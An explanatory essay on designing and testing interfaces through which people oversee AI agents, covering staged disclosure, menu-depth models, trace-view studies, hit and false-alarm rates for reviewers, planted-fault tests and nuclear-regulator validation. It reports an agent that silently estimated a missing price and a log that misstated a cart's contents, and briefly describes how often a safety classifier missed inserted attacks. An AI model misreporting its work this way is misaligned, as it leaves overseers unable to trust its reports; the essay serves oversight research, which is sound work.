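*Blocking Learner Error States in a Training-Wheels System* (Carroll and Carrithers, 1984) describes a version of a word processor with the troublesome functions disabled. These functions stayed in the menus, but choosing one only brought up a message that it was unavailable. In a study with 12 beginners, those who used this version finished a simple task 21% faster, lost less time to errors and scored higher on a test of word-processing basics. It helped both people who learned by trying things out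 and people who learned from a book.

The benefit of starting with a simple version seems to last after learners move to the full one. Catrambone and Carroll (1987), in *Learning a word processing system with training wheels and guided exploration*, report that people who started on the simple "training wheels" version were better at advanced functions of the full program than people who had learned on the full program from the start.

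Training wheels show detail in stages while a person learns, and the simple version is no longer needed once they know the basics. An overview of an agent's trace shows detail in stages every time someone checks the trace, so whatever the overview hides is hidden each time.

### What people don't learn about hidden functions

Early studies of simplified interfaces mainly measured speed and satisfaction. Findlater and McGrenere (2007), in *Evaluating Reduced-Functionality Interfaces According to Feature Findability and Awareness*, also measured awareness, meaning how many functions people notice and remember beyond those they use. They recruited 30 people whose only experience with PowerPoint, if any, was looking at other people's presentations, and gave each person a simple editing task, then a longer, more complex one.

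Ten people had the full menus and toolbars, with 260 commands, for both tasks. Another ten did the simple task with only 44 commands, each of which at least eight of ten frequent users had said they used, and then switched to the full set. The last ten also started with 44 working commands, but could see most of the blocked commands, faded and marked with a small "x".

The people with 44 commands found what they needed significantly faster than those with the full menus. They never ran out of the two minutes allowed for a step, while people with the full menus did so 1.6 times on average. After switching to the full menus, they were no slower than anyone else at finding the commands they had already used.

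At the end, the researchers gave people a list of 20 commands from the full menus that neither task had used, along with five invented ones, and asked which they remembered. After a correction for guessing, people who had used the full menus throughout recognised 7.1 of the 20 on average, and people who had started with 44 commands recognised 3.1. Starting with fewer commands left people knowing less about the rest of the program, even after they had worked with the full menus for the whole second task, which took 26 minutes on average.

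Marking the blocked commands was a poor compromise. The people who used the marked menus recognised 6.2 of the 20, but they were not significantly faster than the people with full menus. Nine of the ten people who used the marked menus said they would rather have the full version, while nine of the ten who had started with the short menus wanted to keep them.

The lost awareness did not slow anyone down in the second task, where all three groups took about equally long to find 18 advanced commands. But the instructions told people at each step what to do and whether to look in a menu or a toolbar. In ordinary work, a PowerPoint user who doesn't know a function exists has no reason to look for it, and does the job some slower way. At the nuclear plant with over 1,100 displays, difficulties often began when operators didn't know what the system could show.

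### The cost of depth

Every stage adds a choice and a wait. Researchers have measured this effect most carefully in menus. A menu's breadth is the number of options at each level, and its depth is the number of levels. A designer can arrange 64 options as one list, two levels of eight, or six levels of two.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes a 1985 experiment by Snowberry, Parkinson and Sisson in which people searched several levels of menus for a target word. They took 4 seconds per search and made errors 3% of the time with broad menus, compared with 6 seconds and 12% with deep menus, although they had more practice with the deep ones.

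A simple model by Lee and MacGregor (1985) shows where the time goes. Suppose a person reads all *b* options at a level, taking *t* seconds for each, and then spends *s* seconds choosing one and waiting for the next level. With *D* levels, the search takes

$$T = D \times (b\,t + s)$$

If it takes 0.1 second to read each option and 1 second per level to choose and wait, a single list of 64 options takes 64 × 0.1 + 1 = 7.4 seconds, mostly for reading. Six levels of two options take 6 × (0.2 + 1) = 7.2 seconds, mostly for choosing and waiting. Two levels of eight take 2 × (0.8 + 1) = 3.6 seconds. The reading time is realistic for short words, since five more options in random order added about half a second in an experiment by Perlman.

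People don't always read every option, though. In an alphabetical list, they can jump to roughly the right place and close in on the word. The time to choose then follows the Hick–Hyman law:

$$t = c + k \log b$$

Here *t* is the average time for one choice, *b* is the number of equally likely options, and *c* and *k* are constants. Each doubling of the options adds the same amount of time, whether from 2 to 4 or from 32 to 64. Landauer and Nachbar (1985) found that this law fitted well when people picked from ranges of numbers or alphabetical words on a touch screen.

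The law has a striking consequence for depth. If there are *N* options in total and *D* levels, then *b* multiplied by itself *D* times gives *N*, and the whole search takes

$$D \times (c + k \log b) = D\,c + k \log N$$

The second term is the same for every arrangement, but *Dc* grows with each level, so the fastest menu is a single list. The table compares the two models, assuming for the Hick–Hyman law that *c* is 1 second and that each doubling of the options adds 0.3 second.

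| Arrangement of 64 options | Person reads every option | Hick–Hyman law |
|---|---|---|
| One list of 64 | 7.4 s | 2.8 s |
| Two levels of eight | 3.6 s | 3.8 s |
| Three levels of four | 4.2 s | 4.8 s |
| Six levels of two | 7.2 s | 7.8 s |

Dix (2010), in *menu breadth*, explains when each model applies. Reading time grows in proportion to the number of options if the list is in no order the person recognises. The Hick–Hyman law fits better if the list has a clear order or the person knows it well, so practice can change which column of the table applies. When Card timed people choosing from 18 options, they took 0.8 seconds with an alphabetical list, 1.3 with one sorted by category and 3.2 with a random one. After about 800 selections from the same menu, the order no longer mattered.

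Alphabetical order helps only people who know the name of what they are looking for. McDonald and colleagues gave some people the exact name of an option and others only a short definition. For those with the definition, a list sorted by category worked best and alphabetical order lost its advantage. Similarly, an operator who knows which page to open for a familiar fault may have to read the options one by one when the fault is unfamiliar. A menu that seems quick in daily use can therefore be slow in an emergency.

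Whether stages help also depends on how long each option takes to read. If each took a second, choosing from one list of 64 would take 65 seconds, two levels of eight would take 18 seconds and three levels of four would take 15 seconds. In Lee and MacGregor's model, the best number of options per level is between four and eight over a wide range of conditions. Entries in an agent's trace are usually sentences or blocks of code, so the model supports stages more strongly for a trace than for a menu of single words.

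### Taking the wrong branch

Both models assume that people choose correctly at every level. A person who picks the right branch 97% of the time will reach the right place 94% of the time through two levels, but only 83% of the time through six. People make more errors when they hurry. Zaphiris (2000), in *Depth Vs Breath in the Arrangement of Web Links*, cites an experiment by Wallace and colleagues in which people told to finish as quickly as possible made 96% more errors with menus and still took 16% longer.

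Zaphiris arranged 64 web pages about Cyprus in five ways and asked 17 people to find facts in them. They took 36.0 seconds on average with six levels of two links and 20.3 seconds with two levels of eight. But a page of 4 links leading to pages of 16 took 21.0 seconds, while a page of 16 leading to pages of 4 took 32.4. Both arrangements have two levels, so the number of levels doesn't fully predict search time. Individual times varied widely, and the clarity of the headings may explain part of the difference.

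A good label lets people predict what lies behind it. Snowberry and colleagues cut errors at the upper levels of a menu from about 14% to 4% by showing the next level's options in advance. Vague labels increase errors. In a study by Dumais and Landauer, people sorted items into categories 45% more accurately when there was no "miscellaneous" category. A button marked "Advanced" or "More" has the same defect, since almost anything could be behind it.

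Designers can often avoid the extra level. Dix suggests putting headings within a single page, so people can find the right section without a click. His example, taken from Landauer and Nachbar, is the list of American states. Showing all 50 is usually quicker than inventing three groups and making people guess which one contains Ohio.

### Three studies of an agent's trace

A person searching a menu can stop once they find the word they want, but a person checking an agent's work doesn't know whether there is a fault to find or where it would be. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, published in February 2026 by researchers mostly at Microsoft Research, tests staged disclosure on this harder problem in three studies of 12 people each. All participants worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents.

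The researchers used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and can run code. Its trace shows the plan, each action and the agent's reason for it, screenshots, and a summary of each group of actions. Users can already hide the details, so the trace has simple stages.

In the study of this existing trace, participants ran three tasks at once. The agent had to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again. Even so, 1 of 9 completed attempts was wrong on the pizza task, 5 of 10 on the recipe task and 10 of 12 on the aquarium task.

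The faults were small, but they mattered. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them then got the right answer. The participant with the wrong pizza order had added two side dishes. The log listed three items in the cart and the participant believed it, but the cart held two.

Participants described the trace as wordy, repetitive and hard to return to after looking away. Many looked mainly at the final answer and opened the details only if something seemed off. One saw that the agent had taken its aquarium prices from an unofficial website, remarked that this rather defeated the point, and decided to trust it. Of the 31 results, 16 were wrong, which shows that wrong answers got past people who had access to every detail. That count doesn't measure how well people detect errors, because the agent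 caused most of the faults and some had no easy fix.

### A flowchart, a paragraph and a checklist

The researchers then designed three shorter views of a finished run and wrote their contents by hand. Clicking an item in any view opened the relevant screenshots with the important part highlighted, and the full trace stayed available.

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
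- The citation view was a short text that justified the answer, with underlined phrases linked to the evidence.
- The specification view was a checklist of what had to be true for the answer to be correct, followed by the assumptions the agent had made.

Twelve people, eight of them from the earlier study, judged whether the agent's answers were correct. With each view, they saw two wrong answers and one right answer. They could also reply that there was too little information, and the researchers accepted that reply as correct for some tasks.

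| View | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

When the agent's answer was wrong, people gave the right verdict in 15 of 23 cases with the checklist, 12 with the citation view and 9 with the flowchart. Each view had its own tasks, which may explain some of the gap. The checklist took the longest, and people using it went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation view. Some found the checklist hard to follow because it separated the facts from the order in which the agent had found them.

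On average, people liked the full trace least of the four displays, but the eight who ranked the displays by how well each supported checking put it first.

### How a sensible summary hides a fault

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they most often said it was because the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done the same.

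An agent can make a mistake in its plan or in carrying the plan out. For the aquarium, a sensible plan is to look up the ticket prices, look up the pass prices, multiply the tickets by four visits and subtract. A flowchart of this plan has four boxes, and it looks the same whether the agent read the child's price on the official page or made it up. If the made-up price is $10 too high, the family's saving comes out $40 too large for that child. Shortening the trace to a flowchart keeps the plan but drops the details of the execution, where this mistake is. A reader could still catch a bad plan from the flowchart, such as one that skips a condition in the request.

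Evidence can reassure people in a similar way. Some participants accepted wrong answers because the display showed a source for every point they could think of. Several didn't open all the screenshots when a point had more than one, and others believed they had checked thoroughly when they had missed something.

### Faster, surer and no better at catching errors

For the last study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full trace. The interface listed the requirements and assumptions, and clicking on one scrolled the trace to the matching text and screenshot. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a red cross if the evidence contradicted it, or a yellow question mark if its status was still unknown.

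Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with a copy of the ordinary trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web. Each effect size in the table is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. An effect size of 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

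| | Ordinary trace | New interface | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time per answer | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence, 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence when people missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

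People who caught an error did so about 40 seconds sooner with the new interface. This is the main gain, but it is uncertain because the interval includes zero. Accuracy rose only from 72.9% to 77.1%, a difference of two verdicts out of 48. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that the two additional correct verdicts came from right answers that people using the ordinary trace had rejected.

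The clearest effect was that people who missed an error were more than a point more confident on the seven-point scale. This was the only effect whose interval excluded zero, and it did so narrowly. The researchers suspect the green ticks were the cause. They had filled in the checklist from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick whenever the trace reported that the agent had met it, even if the report was wrong. A reader could easily mistake such a tick for the result of an independent check.

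Many participants checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere. For example, the multiplication can be correct and the total still wrong if one of the prices is a guess.

A rough calculation shows why links to the details didn't help people catch more. Suppose an overview has eight items, one of them hides a fault, and the reader has time to open three. A reader who picks at random has a 3 in 8 (38%) chance of opening the faulty one. If that item has a question mark, the reader will probably open it first. If it has a green tick and others don't, the reader may never open it. A mistake in the overview matters more than one further down because the overview determines where people look. This is especially true for busy people, who tend to stop opening further displays altogether.

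The interface may be more useful than the study suggests. Many participants did the task again in the browser, which would narrow any difference between the two displays, and several said they wouldn't bother to do that in everyday life. With 12 people, the study could also have missed a real improvement. But its results provide no evidence that a well-organised overview with links makes people better at finding faults.

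### What should stay in the first view

If people look mostly at the first view, designers have to decide what it must always include. Some information is too urgent to leave for a later click, and some would be missed because nothing in the trace would prompt a reader to look for it.

The details of an irreversible action, such as a payment, have to be shown before it happens, because seeing them later doesn't undo it. Magentic-UI pauses for the user's approval before such actions. Participants wanted to be able to propose an alternative at that point, not only accept or refuse. As the pizza order shows, the agent's log can be wrong about what is in the cart, so a request to approve a payment should show the cart itself.

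An agent's assumptions are easy to miss because it may never have treated them as decisions. Seattle's aquarium and children's museum both charge local residents less. The museum lists all its prices on one page, and there the agent consistently assumed that the family lived in Washington State. The aquarium makes residents tick a box to see their price, and there the agent consistently assumed that the family lived elsewhere. The agent took whichever path was easiest, and no step in the trace records a choice about where the family lives. Only two of the 12 participants noticed the assumption about the aquarium, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. In the later studies, people praised the lists of assumptions, and a few used them to find errors.

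A display that lists only evidence also hides what the agent looked for and didn't find. One participant preferred the checklist because it showed what the agent couldn't find, while the other two views conveyed unjustified confidence. The words "child's price not found, estimated" next to the aquarium answer would have pointed people to the most common fault. The display should also separate what the agent couldn't find from what the evidence contradicts, because a missing price calls for another search, while a contradicted one calls for a new answer. Participants also wanted to know which sources the agent had used and which it had passed over, because they could check individual facts but not whether the search was complete.

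This list could grow until the first view is as long as the trace. The researchers expect that questions about every small decision would overburden users. One participant suggested ordering the assumptions by importance. A reasonable measure of importance is how much the answer would change if the assumption were false. The saving depends on whether the family lives in Washington, so that assumption belongs at the top.

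Users' priorities also change during the work. One participant accepted five tuna recipes out of six as good enough, and others added to an order after seeing the menu. A checklist fixed at the start can therefore test the answer against an outdated request. Several participants asked for a way to edit the requirements and assumptions and have the agent act on the changes.

Producing the list is the harder problem. People wrote it in these studies, but in a real product a program would have to recognise the agent's assumptions and failed searches. If the program missed one, the reader would see a shorter list with no sign that anything was missing. When a run came with few or no assumptions, two participants already worried that the overview had left something out. The researchers note that an automated version would make its own mistakes and would need a separate test of whether it helps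 people oversee the agent.

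## How can one test whether an interface lets people oversee?

To test whether an interface lets people oversee an AI system, evaluators have to include known faults in what people see and count how many those people catch. Most evaluations use easier measures. They ask people how confident or satisfied they felt, or log how much they clicked and read.

### Feeling careful, being busy and catching faults

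Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three senses of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked the agent's work. Behavioural oversight is the checking an observer can see, such as opening the code, rereading the requirements or running a test. Effective oversight is whether people found the fault and fixed it.

In their programming experiment, confidence was almost useless as a sign of effective oversight. In the first round, people who fixed a silent fault rated their confidence 4.30 out of 5 on average, and people who missed it rated theirs 4.12. Ratings of thoroughness were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings, so a manager could not use them to compare two reviewers. Sixteen people caught one silent fault and missed the other, and ten of them rated themselves more thorough on the one they caught.

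Judging reviewers by their keystrokes can even favor those who miss faults. People who caught a silent fault spent 62% of the task without typing, perhaps because they were reading and thinking, compared with 43% for people who missed it. Eye tracking and heart rate were not reliable indicators either.

Satisfaction has the same weakness. The Norwegian simulator crews strongly preferred some alarm displays that made no measurable difference to how they ran the plant. The checklist of an agent's work made people more confident in answers they had wrongly accepted.

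### Hits and false alarms

The share of faulty items that a reviewer rejects means little without the share of sound items that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Signal detection theory, which Gaube and colleagues apply to monitoring AI, therefore uses both. The first is called the hit rate and the second the false-alarm rate.

The theory derives two quantities from these rates. *Sensitivity* (written *d′*) measures how well the reviewer tells faulty items from sound ones. *Bias*, or the criterion (*c*), measures how much evidence of a problem the reviewer needs before rejecting, as *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) explains in a study of AI models that review other systems' recommendations. With *H* for the hit rate and *F* for the false-alarm rate,

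$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Here *z* turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(16%) is about −1. A *d′* of 0 means the reviewer rejects faulty and sound items at the same rate, which is no better than guessing. A positive *c* means the reviewer leans towards approving. The formulas assume that how dangerous items look follows one bell curve for faulty items and another of equal width for sound ones, which is only roughly true of real commands.

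In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, but the company did not publish how many safe ones they refused. Suppose they refused 3%, the share of permission prompts that Claude Code users refuse in ordinary work. Then

$$d' = z(0.136) - z(0.03) \approx -1.10 + 1.88 \approx 0.8$$

and *c* is about 1.5. The testers could tell dangerous commands from safe ones to some extent, but leaned heavily towards approving. Telling them to be stricter would have been expensive. With the same sensitivity, catching half of the dangerous commands would mean refusing about 22% of the safe ones.

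The 3% is borrowed from different people doing their own work, who may refuse a safe command because they want a different approach. The 0.8 is therefore an illustration, not a finding. The missing figure also makes the effect of fatigue impossible to interpret. The fall in refusals over a session, from about 17% to about 5%, fits two different explanations:

| | Dangerous commands refused | Safe commands refused (assumed) | *d′* | *c* |
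|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 17% | 3% | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Late, if tired people see less | 5% | 3% | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Late, if tired people say yes more readily | 5% | 0.5% | 0.9 | 2.1 |

If fatigue makes reviewers worse at telling harmful commands from safe ones, they need rest or clearer prompts, but if it only makes them more willing to approve, showing them fewer harmless prompts might be enough. Every session contains many safe commands, so it takes experimenters little extra work to measure how often reviewers reject them.

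### A test that an organisation could run

Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors, which they call canaries, in an agent's output. A reviewer who misses them may need a break, a change of task or more training. Testers can also use canaries to compare two interfaces if they show the same errors in each to reviewers of similar skill.

The organisation first has to choose which kinds of fault to plant. An interface that exposes a destructive command may not help people notice code that passes its tests but breaks a requirement, so the test needs a separate result for each kind. The faults should also vary in size, because a test that uses only obvious faults will make an interface look better than it is. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings the researchers had altered. The experts caught 29% of the smallest planted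 errors, 41% of the middle ones and 55% of the largest, and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings.

People also have to agree on what counts as a fault. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had an AI model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and label 125 actions by coding agents. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 of the actions safe, and the cautious one labelled 45 safe. Human experts might agree more or less than these simulated reviewers did. Several experts should label the planted items independently, or the test may record a defensible approval as a miss.

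A test's workload has to resemble ordinary work, with the usual number of agents, sessions as long as real ones, and faults as rare as practical, because people catch more when danger is common. Running the test at several workloads would also show where reviewers become overloaded. Turan simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for 25 decisions and then tires. Sending this reviewer 64% of the actions let 42% of the dangerous actions through, and sending every action let 57% of them through. Turan assumed the rate of tiring, so the simulation doesn't predict how real reviewers will perform, though it is a reason to measure them.

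Testers can measure what a human reviewer contributes by also running the agent with no reviewer and with only an automated one. Without any reviewer, a sandbox or a later test may still stop some of the planted faults. A person may also add very little to what an automated reviewer catches, as in Anthropic's experiment.

The automated reviewer should be tested on faults that its makers have never seen. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and told Anthropic about some of the successful ones. After Anthropic strengthened its classifier, Apollo retested it on undisclosed attacks. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

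### How many faults are enough?

If a reviewer misses a share *m* of faults, the chance of catching all of *n* planted faults is (1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 30 faults and a true miss rate of 10%, that chance is about 4%. So even if a reviewer catches all 30, the test can't rule out a miss rate of nearly 10% at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% takes about 300 planted faults with no misses.

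Comparing two interfaces also requires many faults. If a new display raised the true catch rate from 40% to 60%, a large improvement, a test would need about 100 planted faults per interface to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. The study that combined a checklist with an agent's full trace had only 24 wrong answers per interface.

Keeping faults rare makes the test longer. If one prompt in 50 is a planted fault, 30 planted faults require 1,500 prompts, or more than six hours of reviewing at 15 seconds each. Spreading the prompts over several people is better than giving them all to one, but the analysis then has to allow for differences between reviewers, because one careless reviewer can cause most of the misses.

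### Do people behave normally when someone is testing them?

The NRC warns applicants that people who know they are being watched may try harder, or try to produce the result they think the testers want. If trying harder is the main effect, a test overstates how well people do at work, so a poor result is more believable than a good one. But a test also removes the consequences of a mistake, which may make people careless.

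Planting faults in ordinary work avoids an artificial test setting. Staff should know that this happens, though not when. Knowing may make them more alert, so the planted faults become part of the oversight, and the measured catch rate will not apply to a team that isn't tested. Mitchell and colleagues add that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance and that employers may reuse the results to judge staff. Staff who want a good score may then learn to recognize planted faults instead of finding real ones.

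A harder objection is that planted faults may not resemble real ones. Anthropic says that the classifier's 7% miss rate on Apollo's attacks should not be taken as its miss rate in real use. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the catch rate varied widely between tasks, which their pilot study had not shown. Copying faults from real incidents reduces this problem, but only for failures that somebody has already noticed.

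An organisation can also estimate how many real faults people miss, without planting any, by having two reviewers check the same work independently. Suppose the first finds 20 faults, the second finds 15, and 10 are the same. The second reviewer found half of the faults the first found, so the second's 15 are probably about half of all the faults. The total is then about 30, of which both reviewers missed about 5.

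The estimate is too low when both reviewers overlook the same things. In Anthropic's experiment, there were known to be 1,053 dangerous commands. Treating the testers and the classifier as the two reviewers gives an estimate of 978, which implies that both missed 35 commands, when they actually missed 110.

### Crews in a simulator

Nuclear regulators have faced this problem for decades, and they require tests with real crews. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets out its review procedure in *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711), which is still in its third revision (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012). Its companion, NUREG-0700, gives detailed guidelines for displays, alarms and controls. The NRC published the fourth revision of NUREG-0700 in January 2026, with a new section on how these parts work together to support a crew.

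Under NUREG-0711, a company seeking approval checks its design on paper in two ways before testing it with crews. It compares the interface with the list of tasks and records a discrepancy if a task lacks a display or a display serves no task. It then compares each item with the design guidelines. After resolving the significant problems, it runs what the NRC calls integrated system validation, in which crews handle simulated events using the complete control room.

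Several of the rules for this test would suit AI tools:

- The people who run the test must have had no part in the design.
- The crews must be typical operators. The company may not pick its best crews, its own designers or people who took part in earlier evaluations.
- Crews train until their performance stops improving, but not on the test scenarios.
- The scenarios must include heavy workloads, sudden bursts of activity after quiet periods and, where possible, fatigue. Easy or familiar events must not dominate.
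- The company sets the pass mark for each measure in advance, and must fix any failure before the NRC accepts the design.

The company also has to state the limits of its test. For example, the NRC notes that a simulator does not reproduce the conflict between safety and production. A developer with a deadline feels the same conflict at every permission prompt.

The NRC's rules do not solve the problem of small samples, since a validation may involve only a handful of crews. Participants in a workshop whose papers the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2021) published asked whether ordinary statistical tests mean anything in this setting. The NRC instead checks whether several kinds of measure agree, including the state of the plant and the crew's actions, understanding of the situation and workload.

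### Repeating the test every month

Control rooms and the guidance for them change slowly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) drafted a report on failing digital equipment in 2010, adopted its guidelines in 2020 and published the report in December 2025. AI tools, by contrast, may change every month. The NRC asks for a new validation when a modification changes operators' tasks, makes them more demanding or could worsen operators' performance, but a minor change may not need one. By that rule, replacing permission prompts with a classifier would need a new test. A new model probably would too, because it may make different mistakes.

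Even small tests with crews take a lot of staff time. In *Performance Shaping Factors as Operator Performance Measures for Validation*, Mortenson and Boring describe a workshop on a new turbine control system. One crew went through four scenarios with the existing controls on the first day, then repeated them with mock-ups of the new screens on the second. Besides the crew, the two days occupied five evaluators, an instructor from the plant, the supplier's engineer and the interface designers. Mortenson and Boring recommend small studies like this throughout the design process, while problems are still easy to fix.

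Suppose each hour-long session with an AI tool contains one planted fault. A test with 300 faults then takes 300 hours, or about a month's work for two people. A vendor with many customers can do that for every major change, but a team of ten developers cannot. The vendor could run the large test and publish the hit rate and false-alarm rate for each kind of fault. Its customers could plant, say, 30 faults of their own each month, enough to notice if reviewers had stopped paying attention but not if their hit rate had slipped from 60% to 50%.

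### Article 14

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those employers use to select job applicants. Under Article 14, as Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to their tendency to over-rely on the system, interpret its output correctly, and override, reverse or stop it. The article also requires the provider to build suitable oversight tools into the interface. Coding agents are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 does not apply to most developers who supervise them.

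The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to the uses that the Act lists, and the later one to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act lists what overseers must be able to do, but it sets no minimum success rate and does not require a test with planted faults. In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write technical standards for the high-risk duties, including human oversight. Older standards cover how to evaluate control rooms, such as ISO 11064-7 for control centres and IEEE 845 for nuclear plants, but they were not written for AI agents. Gaube and colleagues note that the legal criteria are hard to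 turn into tests and that standard evaluation methods may not be enough.

### A framework without a score

In a framework dated March 2026, Gaube and colleagues, a group of 20 researchers in fields from computer science to law, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this: a person can take over when the system fails, detect its errors, or work with it so well that the two together do better than either alone.

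The framework also separates oversight into layers. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects one report, developers watch for a decline across thousands of reports, and a compliance officer checks that the hospital follows the rules. For each layer, a template lists who oversees, what technology and authority they have, which signals they receive and how they can intervene. The researchers tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other.

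The template includes the "measurable results" of oversight, with lower error rates as an example. It does not include how many faults the overseers catch or how many sound outputs they reject, and the researchers list the evaluation of oversight as an open question. A company could complete the template even if its reviewers approved everything. An additional line for the number and kinds of faults planted, the hit rate, the false-alarm rate, and the version of the system under review would fix this.
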